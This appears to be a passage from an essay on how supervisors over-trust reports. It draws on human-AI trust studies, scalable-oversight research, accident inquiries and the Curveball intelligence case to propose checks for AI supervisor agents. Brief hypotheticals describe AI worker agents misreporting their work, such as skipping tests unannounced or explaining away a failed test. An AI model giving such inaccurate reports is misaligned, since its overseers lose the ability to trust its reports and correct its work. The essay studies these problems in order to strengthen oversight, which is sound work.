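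Low confidence had a larger effect in the opposite direction. When participants started with a wrong answer and the script offered the right one, the ratio of rejections to acceptances was 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence label. A supervisor who responded the same way would make many false rejections when reports were hesitant. Training workers to hedge more might therefore reduce false acceptances but cause a greater loss through rejected good work, although AI judges may treat hedged answers differently from people.

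The sizes of these effects are uncertain because every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. If the puzzles with confident suggestions were easier or harder than the rest, that would distort the comparison. The researchers also kept wrong and misleadingly labelled suggestions out of the first three puzzles so that participants wouldn't distrust the system from the start.

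Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. An AI system that is right 66% of the time and attaches "66%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. The system lacks *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studies this property and measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly.

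They had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and name the commonest of four colours. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence score and could revise. They then learned the right answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AI assistants:

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
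| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

With useless scores, people did about as well as they would have by always copying the AI, but with nearly perfect scores they did much better than either they or the AI did alone. If people had followed that AI only when it was right, and done as well as before on the other 34% of trials, they would have scored 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.84. The participants achieved most of that possible gain. More surprisingly, the assistant in the last row, which was wrong 45% of the time, helped people as much as any other, because people could tell from its scores when to ignore it.

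So people can make good use of confidence when it is informative. But Li and Steyvers showed participants the right answer after every trial, which is ideal for learning what the scores meant. Few supervisors ever get that feedback on a hundred reports in a row.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that checking a report can make a supervisor more vulnerable to a confident mistake. They were studying *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language.

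For each question, participants first said how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave new probabilities. After that, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave their final probabilities. The researchers had told them that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

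After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answers than before, even when the model was wrong. Those who received no further help spent 20 minutes on each of 48 questions, or 16 hours per person. They ended up with the right answer 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer unread.

The research did have some effect, since people moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong. But their written explanations show that searching could also mislead them, as many became more confident because they found nothing that specifically contradicted the model. One participant, defending a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

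Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that 25% of answers are wrong, and that a search exposes 40% of the wrong ones and never contradicts a right one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises from 75% to 83%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%, because the search reduces it to zero for 40% of them. In Recchia's experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. Either people had trusted the model too little before the search, or they treated finding nothing as much stronger evidence than it was.

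Under the checking rule, a check that catches few errors is a waste of effort. Recchia's result suggests that such a check can also do harm, by leaving the supervisor more confident in a false report than if it had accepted the report unchecked, with some doubt. If the supervisor then tells a user that it "verified" the claim, the user will be more confident too.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. They did no better, getting 73% right. When the model's answer was wrong, experts in the field judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. So asking a worker model how to check its own report may not produce a useful check.

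In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people chat freely with an older model before answering questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who used it were right 69% of the time. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In an earlier, longer version of the paper (2025), the researchers also report that these two-sided arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

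Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result by Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people working with a model did better on difficult questions than either the model or people alone. On the factual questions, conversations averaged 4.5 turns when they ended in a right answer and 5.6 otherwise, and people did best when they didn't consult the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on everything else. That strategy raises the combined score without anybody catching a mistake by examining the model's reasoning, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person does. The evidence from the transcripts is inconclusive, because hard questions may also lead to longer conversations.

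Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues deferred to a source they knew was usually right, which may be a stronger influence than a confident tone. The researchers didn't vary how confident the model sounded.

### Conclusions or evidence

If people defer to a model's conclusion, it might help to show them only its evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people recruited online to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a judgement. To measure its confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common judgement. This score was fairly well calibrated and did not rely on the checker's own statements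 of confidence.

Overall, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, and unaided people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. To find out what kind of help would make people more accurate still on these sentences, the researchers tested ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output, along with warnings that it could be misleading.

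On the difficult sentences, only showing people the search results and quotations, without the checker's reasoning or judgement, significantly improved overall accuracy. People who saw this evidence were right 73.3% of the time, against 69.3% for unaided people. When the checker's hidden judgement was right, they scored 79.3%, against 71.3% unaided. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5%, so the evidence did not lower accuracy even then.

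People who also saw the checker's reasoning and judgement did better than that when the checker was right, scoring 84% to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A judgement shown with only a confidence score also misled people, while a judgement alone had no clear effect of this kind.

Jain and colleagues chose these sentences because the checker's confidence was low, and people saw those low scores. They over-relied on the checker even when the scores indicated that it was little better than a coin toss. An accurate confidence score may therefore not protect a supervisor who also reads a persuasive explanation.

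Quotations may do less harm because they can be accurate and useful even if the checker draws the wrong conclusion from them. The software also guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, whereas a worker's summary of its sources has no such guarantee. But evidence also has to be informative. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, and neither did a pair of opposing arguments from the checker, possibly because people ignored them.

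The checker's confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should look at. Jain and colleagues accepted its judgement whenever its confidence was above 62% and sent the remaining sentences to people who had the quotations, whose majority vote decided the answer. This method got 91.3% of all sentences right. It applied the checking rule with a confidence score good enough to justify leaving most judgements unchecked.

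Even so, their figures imply that roughly three quarters of the remaining errors were among the confident judgements that nobody reviewed. Having people review those too would probably have added errors, because the checker was more accurate than people on such sentences. The available reviewers could not be expected to catch these errors, so letting them through was not over-trust.

The best kind of help also changed as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the checker's full output, including its judgement and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

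## Accident inquiries where a report was accepted unchecked

Supervisors on ships, railways, oil rigs and space missions have far more to lose than the participants in Sah's experiments, and they usually have the authority to demand evidence, but they too accept reports unchecked. Inquiries into four accidents describe how this happened. In each case, a check would have taken little time or effort compared with what was at stake, but nobody made it, for reasons that differed between the accidents.

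### Silence taken as a good report

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) gives the death toll as 193, five more than the original investigation had confirmed.

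Mr Justice Sheen, who led that investigation, found that nobody had told the captain the doors were shut. Under the ship's standing orders, heads of department had to report anything that would make her unready for sea, and the captain was to assume she was ready if he heard nothing. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but he left for the bridge after seeing a man he took to be the assistant bosun on his way to close them, and the captain sailed after receiving no report of a problem.

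Silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong if someone would have noticed a problem and reported it. Suppose a ferry's doors are still open at sailing time on 10 of every 10,000 trips, and on 9 of those 10 somebody sees them and tells the captain. Silence then lowers the chance of open doors from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the doors stay open only when the man responsible for both closing them and reporting problems is asleep. The captain then hears nothing on all 10 trips, so silence leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000. On the Herald, the same lapse left the doors open and kept the person best placed to report it from doing so.

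If the rule had been to wait for a report that the doors were shut, the sleeping crewman's silence would not have counted as the all-clear. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge, but asking for confirmation would have taken only a minute or two. An indicator light would have let him check at a glance. Captains in the company's fleet had asked for such lights before the accident, but managers ashore turned them down. One replied that the company already paid someone to close the doors.

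An AI supervisor relies on silence when it treats the absence of an error message as a sign that a job went well, as it might with the worker that skipped twenty tests. It can avoid this by requiring each worker to state how many tests it ran and rejecting any report without a number. This only helps when a report is missing, as when a sleeping man can't confirm that the doors are shut, and doesn't stop a worker that lost count from reporting the wrong number.

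### A good name that nobody had tested

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one at Clapham Junction in London, because a signal that should have been red wasn't. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. In *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*, Hidden (1989) traced the fault to rewiring that a senior technician, Mr Hemingway, had done two weeks earlier. Mr Hemingway was a good worker, and his supervisor relied on him.

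Hemingway had to replace an old wire between a relay (an electrically operated switch) and a fuse. He should have disconnected the old wire at both ends, cut it back, taped it and tied it out of the way. Instead he left it connected at the fuse and pushed the bare end aside at the relay. The signal worked normally until Sunday 11 December, when Hemingway changed the neighbouring relay and the old wire sprang back against its old terminal. The next morning, current through that wire kept the signal from turning red when a train was in the section ahead.

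Hemingway's supervisor, Mr Bumstead, spent the day of the rewiring outside with a gang working on the tracks and never entered the relay room. He was short of staff and thought well of Hemingway. The testing engineer, Mr Dray, was responsible for the last check. He tested whether the signalling worked but didn't inspect the wiring, then signed a certificate stating that the work matched the diagrams and had passed the tests in the department's written instruction. Hidden found that neither Dray nor the colleague who had drafted the certificate was trying to follow that instruction.

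The instruction required an independent *wire count*, in which somebody other than the installer compares the number of wires on each terminal with the number on the diagram. The diagram showed one wire on the fuse and there were two, so a count would have exposed the mistake. Hemingway finished around one o'clock and testing didn't start until after two. Two other men waiting in the signal box could have helped.

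The count would have been worth making even if those men had been busy. Hemingway earned about £8,000 a year before overtime, or roughly £4 an hour. If a count took two people an hour at double pay, it would have cost £16. Suppose a collision does £16 million of harm, which is less than half a million pounds for each of the 35 deaths. Under the checking rule, the count is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing such a collision. This was clear before the accident, because trains ran less than two minutes apart in the rush hour and a signal that failed to turn red could obviously cause a crash.

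Bumstead had some reason to trust Hemingway, who had worked for British Rail for sixteen years, had his colleagues' respect and had never drawn a complaint about his work. But Hidden found that Hemingway had never cut back or tied up old wires, and that nobody had ever told him this was wrong. He had drawn no complaints because no supervisor had looked at his work properly, so here too the lack of complaints was no evidence that the work was good.

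He had also left the wire on the fuse and used no tape, two mistakes that were out of character. Hidden concluded that somebody had interrupted him and that he then thought he had finished. Even a real record of excellent work couldn't have ruled out such a slip. The installer would also have trouble finding it, because he may see what he meant to do instead of what he did.

Sending Bumstead into the relay room might not have helped much either. He said he usually walked around the racks to check that no wires were touching live contacts and that new wires were taped. The lighting was poor and he didn't carry a lamp, so he only looked at the tops of relays at eye level. Hidden thought such an inspection was unlikely to have found anything. Under the checking rule, a glance has a very different catch rate from a wire count, but a supervisor who remembers only that he "checked" will treat them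 as equal.

The minister who presented the Hidden inquiry's findings on Clapham told the British Parliament that routine checks could and should have found the fault (Hansard, 1989). In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), the Rail Accident Investigation Branch saw similarities between Clapham and another accident involving signalling work, and worried that the industry was forgetting Hidden's findings.

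### An explanation for an alarming result

Unlike anyone at Clapham, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had the evidence in front of them. On 20 April 2010 they were preparing to leave a well that they had just drilled and sealed with cement for its operator, BP. They checked the seal with a *negative pressure test*, in which the crew reduces the pressure inside the well. The pressure then stays low if the seal is good and rises again if oil or gas is leaking in.

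The pressure in the drill pipe rose again, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. BP's two managers on board, called well site leaders, had to decide whether the well had passed the test. They later said that a member of the drilling crew told them the reading came from a "bladder effect". According to this explanation, heavy fluid higher up was pressing on a closed rubber seal, which transmitted the pressure to the fluid below, so the reading had nothing to do with the cement.

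The blog post *BP fixed a negative pressure test before the well blew* (emptywheel, 2010) quotes an early description of BP's internal inquiry that gives the order of events. The crew first ran the negative pressure test on the drill pipe, although the plan was to use the *kill line*, a separate pipe into the well. After an abnormal result, they repeated the test on the kill line, and by 7:55 p.m. they were satisfied that it had succeeded. BP's investigator called the abnormal reading an "indicator of a very large abnormality" and thought accepting the test may have been a fundamental mistake. The well blew out about two hours after the crew accepted the test, and eleven people died.

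The second test didn't make the first result go away. Both pipes led to the same well, so the crew still had to explain why one showed high pressure and the other showed none. A blockage in the kill line could have produced the reassuring result. Here is an invented example of how to combine the two readings, assuming that each is independent of the other once the state of the seal is known:

| Reading | Chance if the seal holds | Chance if the seal leaks |
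|---|---|---|
| High pressure in the drill pipe | 5% | 90% |
| No flow from the kill line | 95% | 20% |

Suppose the crew starts out thinking there is a 5% chance of a leak. The kill-line result alone lowers that to about 1%, but both results together raise it to about 17%, because the first reading points to a leak more strongly than the kill-line result points away from one. A crew that explains away the first reading and keeps only the kill-line result therefore ends up much more confident that there is no leak than the evidence justifies.

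Accepting the bladder explanation was over-trust because the well site leaders already had the evidence against it, even without a further check. Bartlit Beck, the law firm of the lawyer who led the commission's investigation, calls the explanations they accepted "facially implausible" in its summary, *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. Less than a week after the blowout, one of the two leaders wrote to senior BP engineers that he still believed in the bladder effect, and a BP vice-president replied with a string of question marks.

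Judging by that reply, the missing check would have been quick and inexpensive. The well site leaders could have phoned engineers ashore during the test and asked whether a bladder effect could produce such a reading. The call would have taken minutes. The whole operation cost BP around $1 million a day, so even three hours of discussion and retesting would have cost about $125,000.

It's harder to say why they didn't ask. The crew had no standard written procedure for interpreting the test, so no reading automatically stopped the work. The crew member's explanation also let the work continue and came from somebody with long experience on rigs. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, saw a broader pattern of people at the well going ahead despite several signs of danger, including the repeated pressure tests. They concluded that those in charge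 had thought too little about risk, and they questioned whether key personnel knew enough. A supervisor who doesn't know enough to recognise a bad explanation will find it hard to reject one given confidently.

A similar exchange could easily happen between two AI agents. Suppose a worker reports that one test failed but that the failure is "a known problem with the test environment". The supervisor should check what else would be true if that explanation were right. For example, it could run the same test on the old version of the code to see whether it fails there too.

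### Doubts that shrank on the way up

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts aboard. A piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study drawn from the accident investigation (NASA, 2011). The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, after hot gas entered the damaged wing.

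NASA's managers heard about the strike early. According to the investigators' account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, shuttle manager Wayne Hale telephoned both Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, and Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle programme. A group of engineers, later known as the Debris Assessment Team, asked for the whole holiday weekend to analyse the strike. While they worked, people emailed each other about how well the wing's protective panels could withstand it.

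The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the analysis that followed. The engineers used a computer model that predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the heat-resistant tiles. It predicted serious damage, but they discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests. According to the title of a slide they presented, the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the predictions erred on the safe side. Near the bottom, the slide listed the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 for the test pieces. The foam was thus about 640 times larger than the test pieces that claim was based on, and it had struck near panels made of a different material from the tiles.

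A manager heard the engineers' presentation and summarised it for Ham's team, telling them that the foam might have caused damage that would need repair after landing but posed no danger to the flight. The summary omitted most of the doubts about size, location and the model. This could happen without anyone lying, because at each step somebody passed on the conclusion and left out part of what it was based on. Reviewers of intelligence failures have found the same pattern.

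Missing caveats are particularly hard for a supervisor to notice, because "The analysis shows no danger" could summarise a thorough study or a guess far outside the tested range. Ham's team could have found out which it was in a minute by asking how large the pieces in the tests had been, and the answer was already on the slide.

A more demanding check was also available. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, which might have meant turning the shuttle and using some of the crew's time. Ham stopped the effort after she couldn't find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers were in effect being asked to prove that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to find out.

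Some managers also gave up the check because they thought nothing could be done if the wing was damaged, a claim nobody had examined. If true, it would have been a good reason not to look, because a check is only useful if the supervisor can act on the result. The investigators later studied whether the crew could have repaired the wing or been rescued by another shuttle. Both would have been very risky, but neither was clearly impossible.

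In their synopsis, published by Spaceflight Now, the investigators called NASA's management practices "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam. As a modest start, a supervisor that works through several layers of agents could ask each layer to keep the original wording of any reservation. A better report might read, "No danger predicted, but the model has only been tested on debris 640 times smaller."

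### Why a second checker may not help

At Clapham, the installer, the supervisor and the tester could each have found the extra wire. Hidden shows how all three failed to. Each could believe that the wiring was somebody else's concern. Hemingway, the installer, counted wires as he worked but did no final count. Bumstead, the supervisor, expected him to check his own work, as installers had done for years. Dray, the tester, thought that the supervisors or leading technicians would check the wiring, and said that he needed to stay near the telephone.

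In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examines whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. He describes three ways backups can backfire. People may put in less effort because they expect others to do the job, which he calls social shirking. They may also take bigger risks because they feel protected. And the backup may share a failure with the original or cause one itself, as when an extra guard turns out to be a thief.

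A second checker only multiplies protection if the two fail independently and both keep trying. Suppose 100 pieces of work contain an error:

| Arrangement | Errors that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| One checker who catches 90% | 10 |
| Two independent checkers who each catch 90% | 1 |
| Two independent checkers who each relax and catch 68% | about 10 |
| Two independent checkers who each relax and catch 60% | 16 |
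| Two checkers who each catch 90% but miss the same errors | 10 |

If two checkers each relax from catching 90% of errors to catching 60%, together they catch fewer than one careful checker would alone. Having a second checker also makes the system look safer than it is, which can encourage everyone to relax further.

The Clapham accident involved both neglected duties and shared blind spots. Bumstead had never received the written instruction that required the count. Dray had a copy but didn't think it was his responsibility to do the count. His predecessor, Mr Callander, had only glanced through the instruction, and Hidden concluded that the count would still not have happened if Callander had been testing that day. Hemingway's unsafe way of dealing with old wires was also common among technicians and even supervisors. A fourth person from the same department would probably have missed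 the same things.

One remedy is to give the job to a named person who can't assume that somebody else has done it. One of Hidden's recommendations was that each new signalling project have "one clearly identified person in overall charge". This addresses shirking, but the person in charge may still not know what to look for. Formal responsibility also doesn't ensure that a check is done. Dray's signature on the certificate made him formally responsible for a count that he had neither done nor ordered, and anyone who relied on the certificate would have been worse off than someone who knew that no count had taken place.

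Both problems can also occur in AI systems. If a developer adds a reviewing model between a worker and its supervisor, the supervisor may accept anything that passes review. A reviewer that is a copy of the worker's model may also misread the test log in the same way the worker did. It would be safer for the reviewer to count the tests in the log before seeing the worker's total, and to list in its report what it examined.

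### When the junior knows better

Much of the research on aviation accidents concerns a different failure, in which a junior crew member notices a problem but doesn't press the point with the captain. In the Tenerife disaster of 1977, which killed 583 people, the captain of a KLM airliner began his take-off while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain said it was, and the engineer didn't challenge him again.

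Here the junior deferred to the senior's confidence, whereas Bumstead and the well site leaders put too much trust in people who worked for them or alongside them. The remedies also differ. Airlines train juniors to speak up and captains to listen, which helps when somebody already has a doubt. At Clapham, Hemingway believed that his work was sound, so inviting him to voice concerns would not have revealed the fault, and somebody had to count the wires to find it.

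The two failures can also occur together. During Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who wanted pictures of the wing, drafted an email strongly protesting the decision not to get them, but he didn't send it. His managers saw a reassuring summary and accepted it unchecked, partly because his silence made it seem more widely supported than it was.

An experiment on AI agents should therefore distinguish a worker's deference to its supervisor from a supervisor's trust in its worker. If a worker changes a correct answer after its supervisor disagrees, the worker is deferring to authority, and we can infer little from this about whether the supervisor would accept a false report from the worker.

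### What inquiries can't show

Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they know which wire mattered and can trace events back to the moment when somebody should have looked at it. The people involved saw many wires without knowing which one would matter. Hidden acknowledged the risk of hindsight in his own report, where he compared it to a powerful beam whose lens can distort.

The four cases also can't be used to estimate how often supervisors over-trust reports, or how much more dangerous it is to accept a report than to check it. They weren't picked at random, since each is well known for this kind of failure, and even a random sample could mislead. Suppose supervisors accept 95% of all reports unchecked, and checking does nothing to prevent accidents. Then 95% of accidents would still follow an unchecked report, and four accidents picked at random would all do so about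 81% of the time. To make either estimate, researchers would also need to count the unchecked reports that turned out fine and the accidents that happened despite a check.

The long periods without an accident offer some defence of the people involved. Bumstead had never known anyone to do an independent wire count in a relay room on the day new equipment went into service. If years of uncounted wiring led to one disaster, most of the missing counts would have found nothing dangerous, so a supervisor with limited time might reasonably have spent it on something else.

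That defence is weaker at Clapham, because the count would have taken little time and people were standing idle. The strongest conclusions in the Hidden report also don't depend on how common such accidents are. A fuse that should have had one wire had two, and counting them would have revealed the error. The case shows one way that unchecked acceptance can lead to disaster, and a check that would have prevented it. Columbia supports this less firmly, because better pictures might have come too late to save anyone.

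Airlines partly address the problem of selection with the *Line Operations Safety Audit*, a method that Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed with them in the 1990s. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record hazards, the crew's errors and how the crew responded, whether or not there were any consequences. The airline promises not to use the records to punish individual pilots. Because nearly all these flights end safely, the observers can't work backwards from a crash.

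Such audits have found that errors are common on normal flights and that most have no consequences. This supports part of the objection, since an error that looks damning in an accident report may occur every week without harm. It also supports the inquiries, because it suggests that the lapses they describe aren't limited to crews that crash. Unlike an accident report, an audit can show how often pilots skip a cross-check.

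This method is limited because pilots may behave better with an observer behind them, and the observer can miss an error that the crew also misses. Error rates from cockpits also don't carry over to delegated work, because two pilots see the same instruments, while a supervisor often has only the worker's account. An equivalent audit of AI supervisors would be easier in one respect, because stored transcripts let a researcher randomly sample ordinary tasks after they have finished. For each report, the researcher could record whether the supervisor checked it, how much effort a check would have taken and whether the report was true, including in the many cases where the user noticed nothing wrong.

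## What reviews of intelligence analysis found

Intelligence analysts spend much of their time deciding how far to believe reports from people they have never met. Official reviews have examined one of their worst mistakes in detail, and researchers have scored more than a thousand of their ordinary forecasts. This makes it possible to compare that mistake with the analysts' usual accuracy, which accident inquiries don't allow.

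In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a *National Intelligence Estimate*, a joint assessment for policymakers, stating with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found neither stocks of these weapons nor the mobile laboratories supposedly making them. In the *Case Study* chapter of its report, the commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman (2005) traced the claim about the laboratories almost entirely to one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it.

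### From Curveball to the estimate

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on Iraq's mobile laboratories. The Germans wouldn't let American officers question him, but they sent accounts of their interviews to the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects intelligence from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service passed almost 100 reports to analysts across the government.

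The wording of Curveball's reports changed as they were passed on. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), Curveball spoke English and Arabic, his interviewers translated this into their own language, and Defense HUMINT translated it back into English. A CIA analyst told the committee that this had caused misunderstandings. Lord Butler's British review (2004) found a more serious problem. The Independent's *How 'patchy' intelligence became proof Saddam possessed WMD* quotes his finding that the source's intelligence, correctly reported, would not have fitted the judgement that Iraq had recently produced stocks. Britain's foreign intelligence service had no direct access to the source either. A reader in London could therefore have judged the source's honesty correctly and still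 have been wrong about what he had claimed.

Nobody on the American side took responsibility for finding out who Curveball was. Defense HUMINT officials told the commission that their service was just a "conduit" and that analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but they could not confirm that he had held the job he described. As at Clapham, each group could think that checking was somebody else's job.

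Several people did have doubts:

| When | Doubt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American intelligence official to meet Curveball before the war noticed an apparent hangover, and excellent English that the Germans had said he didn't speak | He told CIA colleagues informally and put his concerns in an email in February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called Curveball "out of control" and couldn't find him | CIA analysts heard about it, but analysts at other agencies didn't |
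| 2001 | Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used | Analysts set it aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service saw behaviour typical of fabricators, though it believed much of his story | CIA analysts kept their confidence in him |

The agencies mentioned none of this in the estimate. They described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning only that his reports were technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have taken it to mean he was reliable. They also attributed their claim about the laboratories to multiple sources. Three other people had mentioned mobile facilities, in one report each, but Defense HUMINT had already declared one of these people a fabricator, and another took back his statements in 2003.

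The wall is the clearest case of over-trust, because analysts had the pictures and accepted Curveball's account anyway. When the CIA questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. Other checks would have been much harder before the war. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal laboratory accident, but investigators obtained them only after the invasion. Pressing the Germans for an interview would have strained an important relationship, but the commission thought the agencies should have pressed harder because so much depended on him.

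### Warnings that grew milder

More serious warnings followed the estimate. A CIA division chief recalled that a German representative told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

In December 2002 one of his subordinates argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. In an email beforehand, she had suggested more mildly that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit". The CIA's biological weapons analyst defended him, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to her as the expert on the case. In a memo the next day, the official wrote that the intelligence agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and he mentioned the remaining doubts only later in the memo.

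His reasons for believing Curveball included "confirmation/replication" of the laboratory design by American contractors. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg investigated this claim and concluded that there were only drawings, not a replica. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. Like the certificate at Clapham, the memo could reassure a reader by citing a check that apparently hadn't taken place.

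The official who had met Curveball finally put his concerns in writing on 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reports that a CIA official replied that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning", but it found no evidence that anybody gave that warning.

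Witnesses disagree about how far the warnings reached. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director, but the deputy director didn't remember this and the director denied it. The commission concluded that criticism of Curveball softened when it was written down and as it moved up the CIA, and it found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed the doubts to Powell. Subordinates may also have had reason to be cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that, after the war, analysts who argued that the CIA should admit it had been duped were forced out of their jobs.

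### How a guess became a fact

The agencies' language became more certain as the doubts shrank. In December 2000 they attributed the evidence of biological weapons production to a single source and wrote that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001 a CIA centre judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units.

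Analysts had received many more reports by then, but mostly from the same man. Suppose each source has a 30% chance of being a fabricator. If nobody can check them, a hundred reports from one source still leave a 30% chance that he invented them all. With one report from each of three unconnected sources, the chance that all three are fabricators is only 2.7%. The commission noticed this problem in the president's daily briefing, where frequent reports on a topic could look like confirmation even if they all came from one source.

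The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that analysts also built judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, which it called *layering*. Analysts thought a particular tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity, and inferred from this that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons. That inference became the main basis for their assessment that Iraq had resumed producing chemical agents and had up to 500 tons of them. If each of three such steps has a 75% chance of being right, and each depends entirely on the one before, the chance that all three are right is 42%. A reader who sees just the last step, marked "probable", would put the chance that it is right at 75%.

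The commission blamed the agencies' assumptions more than any manager. Analysts already believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, which was reasonable given its history, and they took failed searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. But when a search could have found a laboratory and didn't, that is at least slight evidence that the laboratory doesn't exist. Curveball's detail and fluency made him more believable, but he was also telling analysts what they expected to hear, so we can't tell from this case how much his confident manner added to their trust in him.

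### What "serious possibility" means

American intelligence officials had known for decades that readers could misunderstand how sure an analyst was. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, describes an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 his office warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

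Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds of an attack they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. They had argued over the text and agreed on a phrase without agreeing on how likely an attack was.

Such a gap can affect whether a supervisor checks the work. Suppose a worker reports a "serious possibility" that a change broke something. An unnoticed fault does 2 units of harm, and a check catches 90% of faults but takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. If the worker means 80%, a check prevents an expected 1.44 units of harm and is worthwhile. A supervisor who reads the phrase as 20% expects the check to prevent only 0.36 units and skips it.

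Kent proposed five fixed phrases:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers never to attach an adjective to it. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. He agreed with them that readers may miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses it.

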